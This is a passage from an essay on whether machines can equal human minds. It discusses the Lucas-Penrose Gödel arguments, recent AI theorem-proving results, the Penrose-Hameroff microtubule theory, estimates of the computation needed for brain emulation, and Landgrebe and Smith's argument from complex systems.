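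The problem with this reply is that the person gets information the machine does not. If the machine were given the same guarantee as an extra axiom, it could prove G(F) in a few lines. Lucas would say that it had become a different machine, but the person has also learned something she could not work out unaided. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) makes a related point about people who study their own brains. He argues that F could learn of its own consistency from outside evidence without contradiction, because Gödel's theorem only rules out F proving its consistency from its own axioms and rules.

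Lucas also points out that mathematicians have proved some systems consistent. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using principles that go beyond it. His proof is good evidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but if F includes all of a person's methods of proof, she has no further principles to use. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that it is unclear how anyone could check her own methods from outside them.

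### Unidentified machines and inconsistent people

The American philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that nobody can write down G(F) without understanding F's rules. A program equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. A person could then be a machine without being able to find out which one. Engineers are already in a similar position with language models, since they have every number in the program but cannot state the rules by which the model accepts or rejects a theorem.

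In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas thinks Gödel clearly rejected the second possibility, but his theorems do not rule it out.

In his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas calls the claim "you are a machine, but nobody can say which" empty. He also calls it untenable, because for each particular machine he can give an argument that he is not that machine. Neither criticism seems right. A detective can usefully know that one of the guests is the murderer before knowing which one. And Lucas's case-by-case arguments work only if he can tell each time that the machine is consistent, which is what Putnam denied. Lucas answers the worry that a machine's Gödel sentence would be too hard to work out by saying that other mathematicians, and computers, could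 help him. They could help with the calculation, but it would not reveal whether the machine is consistent.

Another reply is that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answers that human contradictions are mistakes which people try to correct, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept both halves of a contradiction and then every other statement. This is true of a machine that draws every conclusion its axioms allow. But a contradiction could be so well hidden in a person's beliefs that nobody ever reasons from it, or the machine could use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. A program could also withdraw statements when it finds a mistake, as mathematicians do. Gödel's theorem applies to a fixed body of theorems, so it would not apply to the program's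 changing list. Lucas thinks this defence of machines makes all reasoning suspect, including the reasoning in favour of machines. That seems too strong, because a method can be fallible and still reliable enough to trust.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave Lucas a Gödel sentence: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. By Lucas's own reasoning, this would make everyone else different from him, but they are hardly a different kind of thing.

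David Lewis, another American philosopher, questioned how much arithmetic Lucas could really produce. He defined "Lucas arithmetic" as ordinary arithmetic plus all the truths that Lucas's method is supposed to yield. No Turing machine could output exactly these truths, but Lewis saw no reason to believe that Lucas could recognise all of them either. Lucas replied that he needs only one truth that the machine cannot produce. One would be enough against a given machine, but Lucas must know that the machine is consistent before he can claim it.

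### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose discussed the subject in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he argues that no "knowably sound" formal system captures human mathematical reasoning. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers accepts Penrose's claim, because a mind that is a sound system F should be unable to establish that F is sound. The two disagree about whether people could be a system whose soundness they cannot recognise. Penrose thinks not, since mathematicians would see that each of F's axioms was true and would not rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians could convert the simulation into axioms and rules, but the "rules" might be about as complicated as the brain.

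The book later contains a second argument, which most early reviewers missed. It concerns an idealised mathematician, here called Anna.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of Anna's methods of mathematical proof, or "Anna is F" for short.
2. Anna trusts her methods to be sound. Under the supposition, she concludes that F is sound.
3. Let F' be F with the added statement "Anna is F". Under the supposition this statement is true, so F' is sound as well.
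4. Anna therefore concludes, under the supposition, that G(F') is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F' cannot prove G(F').
6. But under the supposition Anna has exactly the resources of F', and she has just reached G(F'). This is a contradiction.
7. Therefore Anna is not F, and the same goes for any other formal system.

In this argument, Anna doesn't have to study F to find out whether it is sound, so Benacerraf's objection about complexity has less force. Chalmers thought the argument showed at most that she could not *know* she was F. Penrose (1996) replied that she only needs to suppose she is F.

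Chalmers blames the contradiction on Anna's certainty that she is sound. Drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he shows that this certainty leads to contradiction by itself. Anna can construct a sentence H, "I do not believe H", in the same way as G(F). She then argues: "If I believed H, I would believe that I believe it, and I would also believe that I don't. I never believe contradictions, so I don't believe H." But her conclusion is H, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself. The argument works whether or not she is a machine, so Chalmers concludes that Penrose's contradiction gives no reason to reject the idea that she is one.

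Penrose replied that the contradiction comes from allowing beliefs about every kind of sentence. He describes an imaginary system that judges only Π₁ sentences and is always right about them. The system can privately trust itself without contradiction because the problematic sentence about its own beliefs is not a Π₁ sentence, so the system never has to judge it.

This shows that a self-trusting reasoner is possible. But Penrose's example is not a computer, and he still needs a reason to think that human mathematicians are like it. If Anna is a program and knows which program she is, then Con(F) is a Π₁ sentence about her, and by Gödel's second theorem she cannot prove it by her own methods. Someone who believes in thinking machines can accept Penrose's contradiction and reject Anna's certainty rather than the idea that she is a machine.

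Mathematicians' past mistakes suggest that they can't be certain their reasoning is sound. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error only eleven years later. Penrose distinguishes correctable mistakes like this from "unassailable" truths, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that Penrose never made clear what counts as unassailable.

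Feferman, a logician at Stanford, found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, including a confusion between consistency and a stronger property called omega-consistency. Penrose accepted the corrections, and both men thought his main case was unchanged. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument had not strengthened that opinion.

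*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by making stronger assumptions. It considers an AI system that judges whether programs always stop and may answer "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that asks the system whether the program itself stops, and loops forever if the system answers yes. An accurate system can never answer yes, so the program does stop. People who trust the system to be accurate can work this out, but the system has to abstain. One such program is enough to show that the system is not "human-level", because the paper requires a human-level system to solve every instance that a human can provably solve. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people surpass all machines. The human proof also depends on assuming that the system is accurate, just as Lucas's depended on someone else's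 guarantee.

### Arithmetic that checks itself

A new challenge to Lucas and Penrose comes from Artemov (2026), who argues in *Provability of Consistency* that Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a weaker sense than the one Gödel ruled out.

Gödel's Con(PA) expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) as a single sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an endless list: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and so on. He describes a computable procedure that takes any number and produces a proof of the matching sentence, and he shows that PA can prove that the procedure always works. If the number codes a derivation, the procedure finds how complex the derivation's formulas are. It then uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity to show that every line is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the derivation cannot end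 with it.

Artemov considers the list closer to what "consistent" means. The axioms of Peano arithmetic cannot exclude "non-standard" numbers, which come after all the ordinary ones and do not code any real proof. Con(PA) covers these numbers too, so he thinks it is stronger than consistency requires. In his view, the limitation that Lucas and Penrose attribute to machines concerns only this overly strong sentence, and logic does not prevent a machine from verifying its actual proofs.

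The core proof appeared in a logic journal in 2025, but the claim about Lucas and Penrose is new and seems to me only partly successful. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorems, so Peano arithmetic still cannot prove its Gödel sentence, and Lucas needs only one such sentence. Artemov also admits that a trick procedure would pass the same formal test even if the system were inconsistent. If the procedure found a proof of 0 = 1, it could use the contradiction to "prove" that no such proof exists. To exclude tricks, he requires a genuine informal proof behind the procedure. Lucas could answer that telling a genuine proof from a trick is the insight that machines lack. Artemov defends his approach by arguing that Gödel's also needs an informal judgement, namely that Con(PA) expresses consistency.

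### Machines that prove theorems

AI systems have become much better at proving theorems. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both claimed that their models had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That September, Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 five new problems in combinatorial optimisation. Despite its name, the test did not involve the unprovable Gödel sentences that logicians had argued about. Feldman and Karbasi thought that a good student could solve each problem within a day, though one proved harder than they expected. GPT-5 got three nearly right, and on one of these it refuted the conjecture they had in mind and proved a different result. Its proofs for the other two looked convincing but had deep flaws that only detailed checking revealed.

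Progress since then has been fast. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score on Tier 4 had risen from about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, reached by GPT-6 Astra. The model then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems and reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). FrontierMath checks final answers, not proofs, so a high score does not guarantee sound reasoning.

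On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The manuscripts had been public for only a day when this was written, so it is too early to say how many of those without Lean proofs will survive review.

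These results count heavily against the claim, which some people think Lucas and Penrose proved, that computers will never do original mathematics. The Lean-checked proofs are evidence against it that doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's judgement. The results don't affect Lucas and Penrose's logical argument, because every proof that Lean accepts is a proof in a formal system, and if that system is consistent it has a Gödel sentence, however many theorems the model proves.

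The logical argument also has little bearing on practice. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could reproduce it. Lucas replied that he was concerned with what a living person could still do, not with a completed record. That is a fair answer in a debate about the nature of mind, but an employer who wants theorems, or anyone worried about what machines might do, cares about finite performance.

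### From mathematics to microtubules

Lucas did not look for a physical explanation of insight, because he thought explaining people's actions by their reasons was different from explaining events by physical laws. Penrose, however, is a materialist. If the brain produces mathematical insight and that insight is uncomputable, then some physical process must be uncomputable too, and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle must be false.

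Critics disagree about how closely Penrose's physical theory depends on the Gödel argument. McDermott thought that all of the theory's plausibility came from the argument, but Penrose denies this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, doubts that the two are connected at all. *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, which dismisses Lucas's reasoning as a "dead horse", also treats the physics as a separate issue. The physics can at least be tested separately.

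In quantum theory a particle can be in a *superposition*, a combination of states such as being here and being there. A measurement finds only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose proposes that gravity makes every superposition collapse by itself after a time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between its possible positions. A single electron could stay in superposition for an extremely long time, while a cat would collapse almost at once.

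Stuart Hameroff, an American anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that support a cell's shape and serve as tracks for moving material around it. Penrose and Hameroff propose that tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, can enter superpositions that link up across many neurons. The linked tubulins carry out a quantum computation until E is large enough, and then they collapse together. In the theory, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the resulting tubulin states influence whether neurons fire. Penrose and Hameroff often use a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second. That requires an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules by the formula above.

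### How long a superposition could last

The superposition has to last until gravity collapses it. But stray contact with surrounding molecules also destroys superpositions, a process called *decoherence*, and the brain is warm, wet and crowded. The physicist Max Tegmark (2000), in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

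Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński (2002), in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules*, replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. He had assumed larger separations between superposed states, for example. Using their own figures in his formula, they got a coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short for their model. They also argued that charged particles and ordered water around the microtubule might shield it and lengthen the time another thousandfold, to between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

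Both sides relied on calculations rather than measurements. The reply makes Tegmark's figure look less decisive, but it reaches the required time only by assuming shielding that nobody has shown to work this way in a living neuron. It is also unclear what the brain would gain. Stanley Klein, who reviewed *Shadows of the Mind*, complained that Penrose never identified a change in the connections between neurons that quantum processes could produce and classical ones could not.

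### Experiments with light and anaesthetics

Recent experiments have found unexpected behaviour in microtubules, though on much shorter timescales. In *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* (2023), Kalra and colleagues used ultraviolet light to excite tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, and measured how far the energy spread before the molecules gave it off as light. It travelled about 6.6 nanometres, farther than the standard theory predicted, and the anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane shortened the distance. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures* (2024), Babcock and colleagues combined calculations with measurements of the light that such proteins emit, and found signs that many tryptophans in a microtubule emit light together, a quantum effect.

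These effects last for billionths of a second or less, and 6.6 nanometres is shorter than a single tubulin unit. They show that some quantum effects can occur in microtubules despite the warmth and water, but not that a superposition of tubulin can last for milliseconds across many neurons.

In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan and colleagues (2024) injected rats with either a drug that stabilises microtubules or an inactive solution. They then gave the rats the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose the reflex of turning itself upright. Rats given the drug took 69 seconds longer on average. The result suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, as the Penrose-Hameroff theory predicts. But microtubules also do ordinary mechanical jobs in neurons, and a drug that changes those could delay unconsciousness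 without any quantum effect.

Physicists have also looked for evidence that gravity causes wave function collapse. Donadi and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, used a germanium detector under an Italian mountain to search for the faint radiation that collapse should produce in one version of this idea. They did not find it, and ruled out the simplest form of that version. Penrose's own proposal does not specify a mechanism that would emit such radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out, but this also makes the proposal harder to test.

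### Why quantum effects would not be enough

Even strong evidence of quantum computation in the brain would not show that the mind is beyond computers. A quantum computer could run the same process, and a Turing machine can compute anything a quantum computer can. The randomness of quantum measurements doesn't change this, since a computer with a source of random numbers can reproduce their probabilities.

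Penrose therefore needs new physics as well as quantum physics. In his view, the outcome of a gravitational collapse is neither random nor computable, but he has no equation for it. The new physics would also have to influence neurons in a way that helps mathematicians recognise truths no program could reach. None of the microtubule experiments tested for this. They measured how far energy travels, how proteins emit light and how quickly rats lose consciousness, and a computable process could produce all of those results.

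## How much of the brain's biological detail would have to be copied

Artificial neural networks consist mostly of simple units. Each one adds up its inputs, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes the total through a simple function such as a threshold. Real neurons are much more complicated. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives signals at thousands of junctions called synapses, most of them on branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage in its cell body rises far enough, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels to other neurons. Many kinds of protein influence this process, as do neighbouring cells that are not neurons and chemicals that drift between cells.

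Some critics conclude that the brain is too intricate for any machine to reproduce. Their argument goes roughly like this.

1. To match human intelligence, a machine would have to reproduce the brain processes behind it.
2. These processes depend on every level of biological detail, down to single molecules, so nobody can safely leave a level out.
3. Nobody could measure all that detail or supply the computing power to simulate it.
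4. Therefore no machine will match human intelligence.

Chalmers's argument that people will eventually emulate the brain works only if they can leave out some of its biological detail or reproduce all of it.

### What one neuron can do

One way to measure a neuron's complexity is to find out how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, began with the simplest standard model, an "integrate-and-fire" neuron that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. They then tried a detailed simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. The simulation solves thousands of equations for the voltages along the cell's dendrites. The artificial network received the same inputs as the simulated cell and had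 to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the cell would fire.

The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, it gave the first a higher spike probability about 99 per cent of the time.

Much of the difficulty came from one kind of protein, the NMDA receptor. It sits at synapses and lets current through freely only if the surrounding membrane is already at a raised voltage when a signal arrives. The effect of one input therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version of the study, reports that the full cell required a network five to eight layers deep. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough.

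The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on how precise the imitation has to be, so the common headline "one neuron equals a deep network" overstates this result. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal cell's average firing rate, rather than the timing of each spike. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the newer network did nearly as well with four layers as with seven. However, the cell came from a rat, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size predicted simulated human cells less accurately than simulated rat cells.

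A thing can be hard to predict without being able to compute much, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as a computer. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, an article from the researchers' institute in Jerusalem, equates one neuron with 600 to 900 simple artificial units. It adds that future work must determine how much of this capacity the brain uses.

Recordings from human tissue provide better evidence that a single neuron can do useful work. Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from dendrites in pieces of human cortex kept alive outside the body. They found a new kind of electrical pulse, carried by calcium, that was largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger it and shrank as the stimulus got stronger.

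A dendrite can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A simple threshold unit cannot do this. It must not fire when there is no input, so its threshold has to be above zero. If each input exceeds that threshold by itself, the two together exceed it by more, and the unit fires when it should not. Textbooks therefore used XOR as an example of a task that needs a network with more than one layer.

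It is uncertain whether living brains use this ability. Li, Sun and Zang (2026) point out in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* that the demonstration of XOR relied on a computer model fitted to the recordings. In their own simulations of three human neurons, the effect survived changes in the cell's shape and the position of the synapses, but disappeared when all the synapses fired at the same instant. Matthew Larkum, who worked on the original experiments, said in a news item from the neuroscience centre ECN Berlin that researchers still lack information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

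Three artificial units or a handful of transistors can compute XOR, so even if the brain uses it constantly, the discovery gives no reason to think that a machine cannot do what the neuron does. It is, however, a good reason not to treat one biological neuron as one artificial unit.

### Glia, drifting chemicals and memory inside cells

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells, many of them glia. Glia insulate and feed neurons, but some also help control behaviour. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that glial cells in zebrafish larvae keep track of failed attempts to swim and then make the fish stop trying for a while. A model containing only neurons would leave out this mechanism.

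Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse. Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how whole groups of cells respond. Neuropeptides drift through the space between cells, and gases such as nitric oxide pass through cell membranes. Less is known about how the brain stores memories. Most neuroscientists think it does so largely by changing the strength of synapses, but some suspect that molecules inside the cell store part of them. In 2018 David Glanzman's laboratory in Los Angeles gave sea snails electric shocks, which made their defensive reflexes last longer, and then injected their RNA into snails that had received no shocks. The second group's reflexes then lasted longer too. This falls far short of showing that RNA stores a person's memories of past events, and many neuroscientists doubted that the experiment had transferred a memory at all.

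These processes clearly matter to what a brain does, but they may not add much to the computation needed to simulate one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, argues that most of them are slower or less precisely targeted than spikes. Many neuromodulators take seconds to act, and even the gene activation that biologists call "rapid" takes minutes. If a computer used 10,000 operations a second to simulate the internal chemistry of each of 100 billion neurons, the total would be 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is within the range that Carlsmith estimates for ordinary signalling alone.

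Slow processes may still be complicated, and Eve Marder, a neuroscientist he interviewed, warned that the usual separation between fast and slow processes partly reflects what experimenters can measure. A process can also take little computation to simulate but be very hard to discover.

### The arithmetic

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for the foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. His main estimate multiplies three numbers.

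- The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second, on average. Neurons can fire much faster than this, but if they all averaged even two spikes a second, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.
- Each arriving spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to simulate. One is enough if the spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred leaves room for complications such as the gradual opening and closing of channels in the membrane.

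The low end is 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ operations a second, and the high end is 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks learning and working out whether a neuron fires would fit into roughly the same range. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and sees an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

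The estimate changes if simulating each neuron takes a network like the one that imitated the rat cell. That network has about 9.2 million adjustable numbers and uses each in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for one neuron, and 2 × 10²¹ for 100 billion neurons.

For comparison, Colossus, a computing cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025. Each could do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the moderate precision that AI systems use, so the cluster's theoretical peak was about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

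| What the computer does | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Processes each spike at each synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Runs a classic electrical model of each neuron, without dendrites | 10¹⁷ |
| *Theoretical peak of a large AI cluster in 2025* | *2 × 10²⁰* |
| Runs a seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Runs the detailed cell model that the network imitated | 10²⁴ (very rough) |
| Tracks the random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

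The cluster's speed is about two thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range. It is only a tenth of the estimate that gives every neuron its own network, but a simulation could run at a tenth of normal speed. Memory would be a bigger problem. If every neuron needed its own 9.2 million numbers, storing them would take nearly 10¹⁸ bytes, dozens of times the fast memory on the cluster's chips. Memory also limited a very large brain simulation that Eugene Izhikevich ran in the 2000s. He could not store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to work out the anatomy again at every step.

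The last row is far beyond any foreseeable computer, so emulation would be hopeless if it had to track single molecules. But that figure is the computing needed to track the molecules, which is different from the computing the brain does with them. Physics sets a minimum energy for each operation that erases information, so a brain using 20 watts could perform at most about 10²² such operations a second. Even an estimate that counted states of the microtubules in Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory came to only 10²¹.

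None of these figures measures the effort of finding the right program. The claim that the brain is too intricate to reproduce works as an argument about computing power only if a copy would need detail well below the level of the individual cell.

### A worm, a fly and a grain of mouse brain

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows that computing power is not the main obstacle to emulating a nervous system. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Running a seven-layer network for each neuron would take about 6 × 10¹² operations a second, which a single modern graphics card can supply. Yet Stephen Larson of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, told Carlsmith in 2020 that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Researchers have since produced better models of how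 it moves, but there is still no full emulation.

The map of the worm's wiring shows which neurons connect, but it gives much less information about how they affect one another. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often spread differently from what the anatomy suggested, partly because some neurons communicate through neuropeptides, which bypass the wiring.

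In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an entire adult fruit-fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation using some of the simplest model neurons available, which all followed the same integrate-and-fire rule. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

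Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to part of the fly's visual system. The wiring map did not include the properties of individual cells, so they estimated them by training a network with the same wiring to detect motion. The activity of the simulated neurons agreed with measurements from many earlier experiments on real flies. Both projects suggest that a wiring map with very simple neurons can explain a surprising amount. But both tested particular circuits and tasks, and neither reproduced a fly's whole range of behaviour, let alone what a particular fly had learned.

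In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the living mouse watched films. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had said it was no use asking for almost exactly this, the wiring and firing of a cubic millimetre of brain. His mistake is a reason to be cautious about calling measurements impossible. Still, a human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample, and the method requires a dead brain cut into extremely thin slices.

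Scanning more tissue would not supply all the missing information. Electron microscope images show the size of a synapse, from which researchers can estimate its strength, but they do not directly show how the synapse changes with experience. They also usually don't show which receptors it contains, how readily each cell fires, or which neuromodulators were present at the time. Receptors can matter a great deal: for the rat neuron, one receptor type made the difference between needing a network with one hidden layer to imitate the cell and needing one with seven. A detailed emulation of a human brain cannot be built for now, because nobody knows how to collect the information it would need. Whether that is permanent depends largely on how much of the information is really necessary.

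### Does every detail matter?

In a 2026 paper mainly about consciousness, the neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that the brain's computation doesn't divide into independent scales. A programmer can ignore a computer's transistors because the same program runs on many kinds of chip. In a brain, they argue, molecules, cells and large-scale activity constantly influence one another, so software and hardware can't be cleanly separated. If they are right, a simulation of neurons that ignores what happens inside them may leave out part of the computation.

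The usual reply is that brains tolerate a great deal of small-scale disturbance. A spike arriving at a synapse triggers the release of a chemical signal less than 10 per cent of the time at some synapses and more than 90 per cent of the time at others. In a large brain simulation, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike out of millions, and within half a second the entire pattern of firing was different. Real brains undergo such accidents all the time, and people still speak coherently. Adults also lose neurons as they age, usually without noticing small losses. An emulation would therefore only have to behave in ways typical of the original brain, without reproducing its exact sequence of spikes, which the original would not repeat either.

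Experiments on simpler circuits support this reply. In the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, a small group of neurons produces rhythms that control the stomach muscles. Carlsmith describes a study that simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that versions with very different synapses and cell properties produced almost the same rhythm. But Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that its biological mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do. So a model can reproduce typical behaviour under one set of conditions but fail when the conditions change.

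Random errors in separate cells tend to cancel out, but the same error in every cell does not, which further limits the argument from noise. The anaesthetic ketamine works largely by blocking NMDA receptors, and a large enough dose makes a person unconscious. A brain that tolerates random failures at millions of synapses can still stop working normally if one type of receptor behaves differently everywhere. An emulation could probably leave out most of the randomness in these receptors, but it would still have to reproduce their function.

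Even so, an emulation would not necessarily need simulated receptors. The network that imitated the rat cell has none, but it reproduced their effect on the cell's firing with layers of simple arithmetic and ran far faster than the detailed simulation. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* likewise replaces a detailed cell model with a faster artificial network that reproduces the effects of NMDA receptors. Even if a molecular process influences behaviour, a model may be able to summarise that influence without tracking the molecules, so the influence alone doesn't show that no level can be left out. Engineers, for example, calculate the pressure in a tyre without following individual air molecules.

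Milinkovic and Aru could answer that synapses, unlike air molecules, are not interchangeable, because each has its own history. The existing summaries are also quite limited. The simulated rat cell did not learn, and the summary of it only had to match that simulation, which may itself have left out something important. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, said there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a particular pattern of inputs across its dendrites. Without such measurements, researchers cannot fully check a summary against a living cell.

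There is good evidence that an emulation could leave out some biological detail, but nobody has a tested list of what is safe to omit. Participants in a 2007 workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and a full account of the cell's chemistry. The second would take ten million times as much computing power as the first.

The answer may also depend on the purpose of the copy. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) argues that disputes about conscious AI are largely about which level of description matters. On some theories, a simplified copy that preserves everything a person would say could omit whatever makes that person conscious.

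### Matching without copying

Most AI developers are not trying to copy a brain, so the premise that they have to copy one is the weakest part of the complexity argument as it applies to them. The models that worked through the hardest published sets of mathematics problems in 2026 gained that ability through training, without dendrites, neuromodulators or glia. Neuroscientists have also used training in this way. Alongside the mouse map, members of the MICrONS project published an artificial network that had learned from recordings to predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex would respond to new films, without simulating the biophysics of any cell.

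Biological detail might still explain abilities that machines lack. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, reached a superhuman level by playing about five million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many, yet professionals become very strong within a couple of decades. Perhaps the brain learns from so few games because of chemistry inside its synapses that nobody yet understands, or perhaps evolution gave it a useful starting structure that engineers could supply in some other way. Developers don't have to know which if they can compensate with more data and computing power. They could do this for Go because a computer can generate as many games as it needs, but they can't for a skill that depends on years of experience with a few particular people.

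## The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough

Neuroscientists may one day collect much of the detail needed to copy a brain. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think mathematics still could not turn that detail into a working model of a mind. They made this argument in their 2022 book, kept its core unchanged in the 2025 second edition, and defended it against critics in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. A simplified version of the argument follows.

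1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer intelligence of that level is to emulate this system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build an adequate model of this kind for a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They define AGI as a machine that either equals human intelligence or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They compare hoping to build one to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. They extend the argument to animals, claiming that no machine will ever match the general cognitive abilities of a crow.

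Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument does not need Penrose's uncomputable processes. They agree with the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1972 that AI built on logical rules would fail because human thinking does not follow such rules. But they wanted their own argument to cover every kind of software, including neural networks and methods nobody has invented yet.

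### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour people can predict from equations and fixed rules. A combustion engine is a logic system, however many parts it has. The solar system is also a good approximation of one, if one considers only gravity. Complex systems have seven characteristic properties.

- *Change.* Parts come and go, boundaries shift, and new kinds of part can appear, as when a market gains a new kind of company.
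- *Element-dependent interactions.* Different kinds of part interact differently and can change their roles. Gravity acts on every planet by the same rule, but the molecules in a cell have many separate jobs.
- *Force overlay.* Several of the basic forces of physics act together.
- *Non-ergodicity.* Averages over the system's possible states do not reveal the path it will take.
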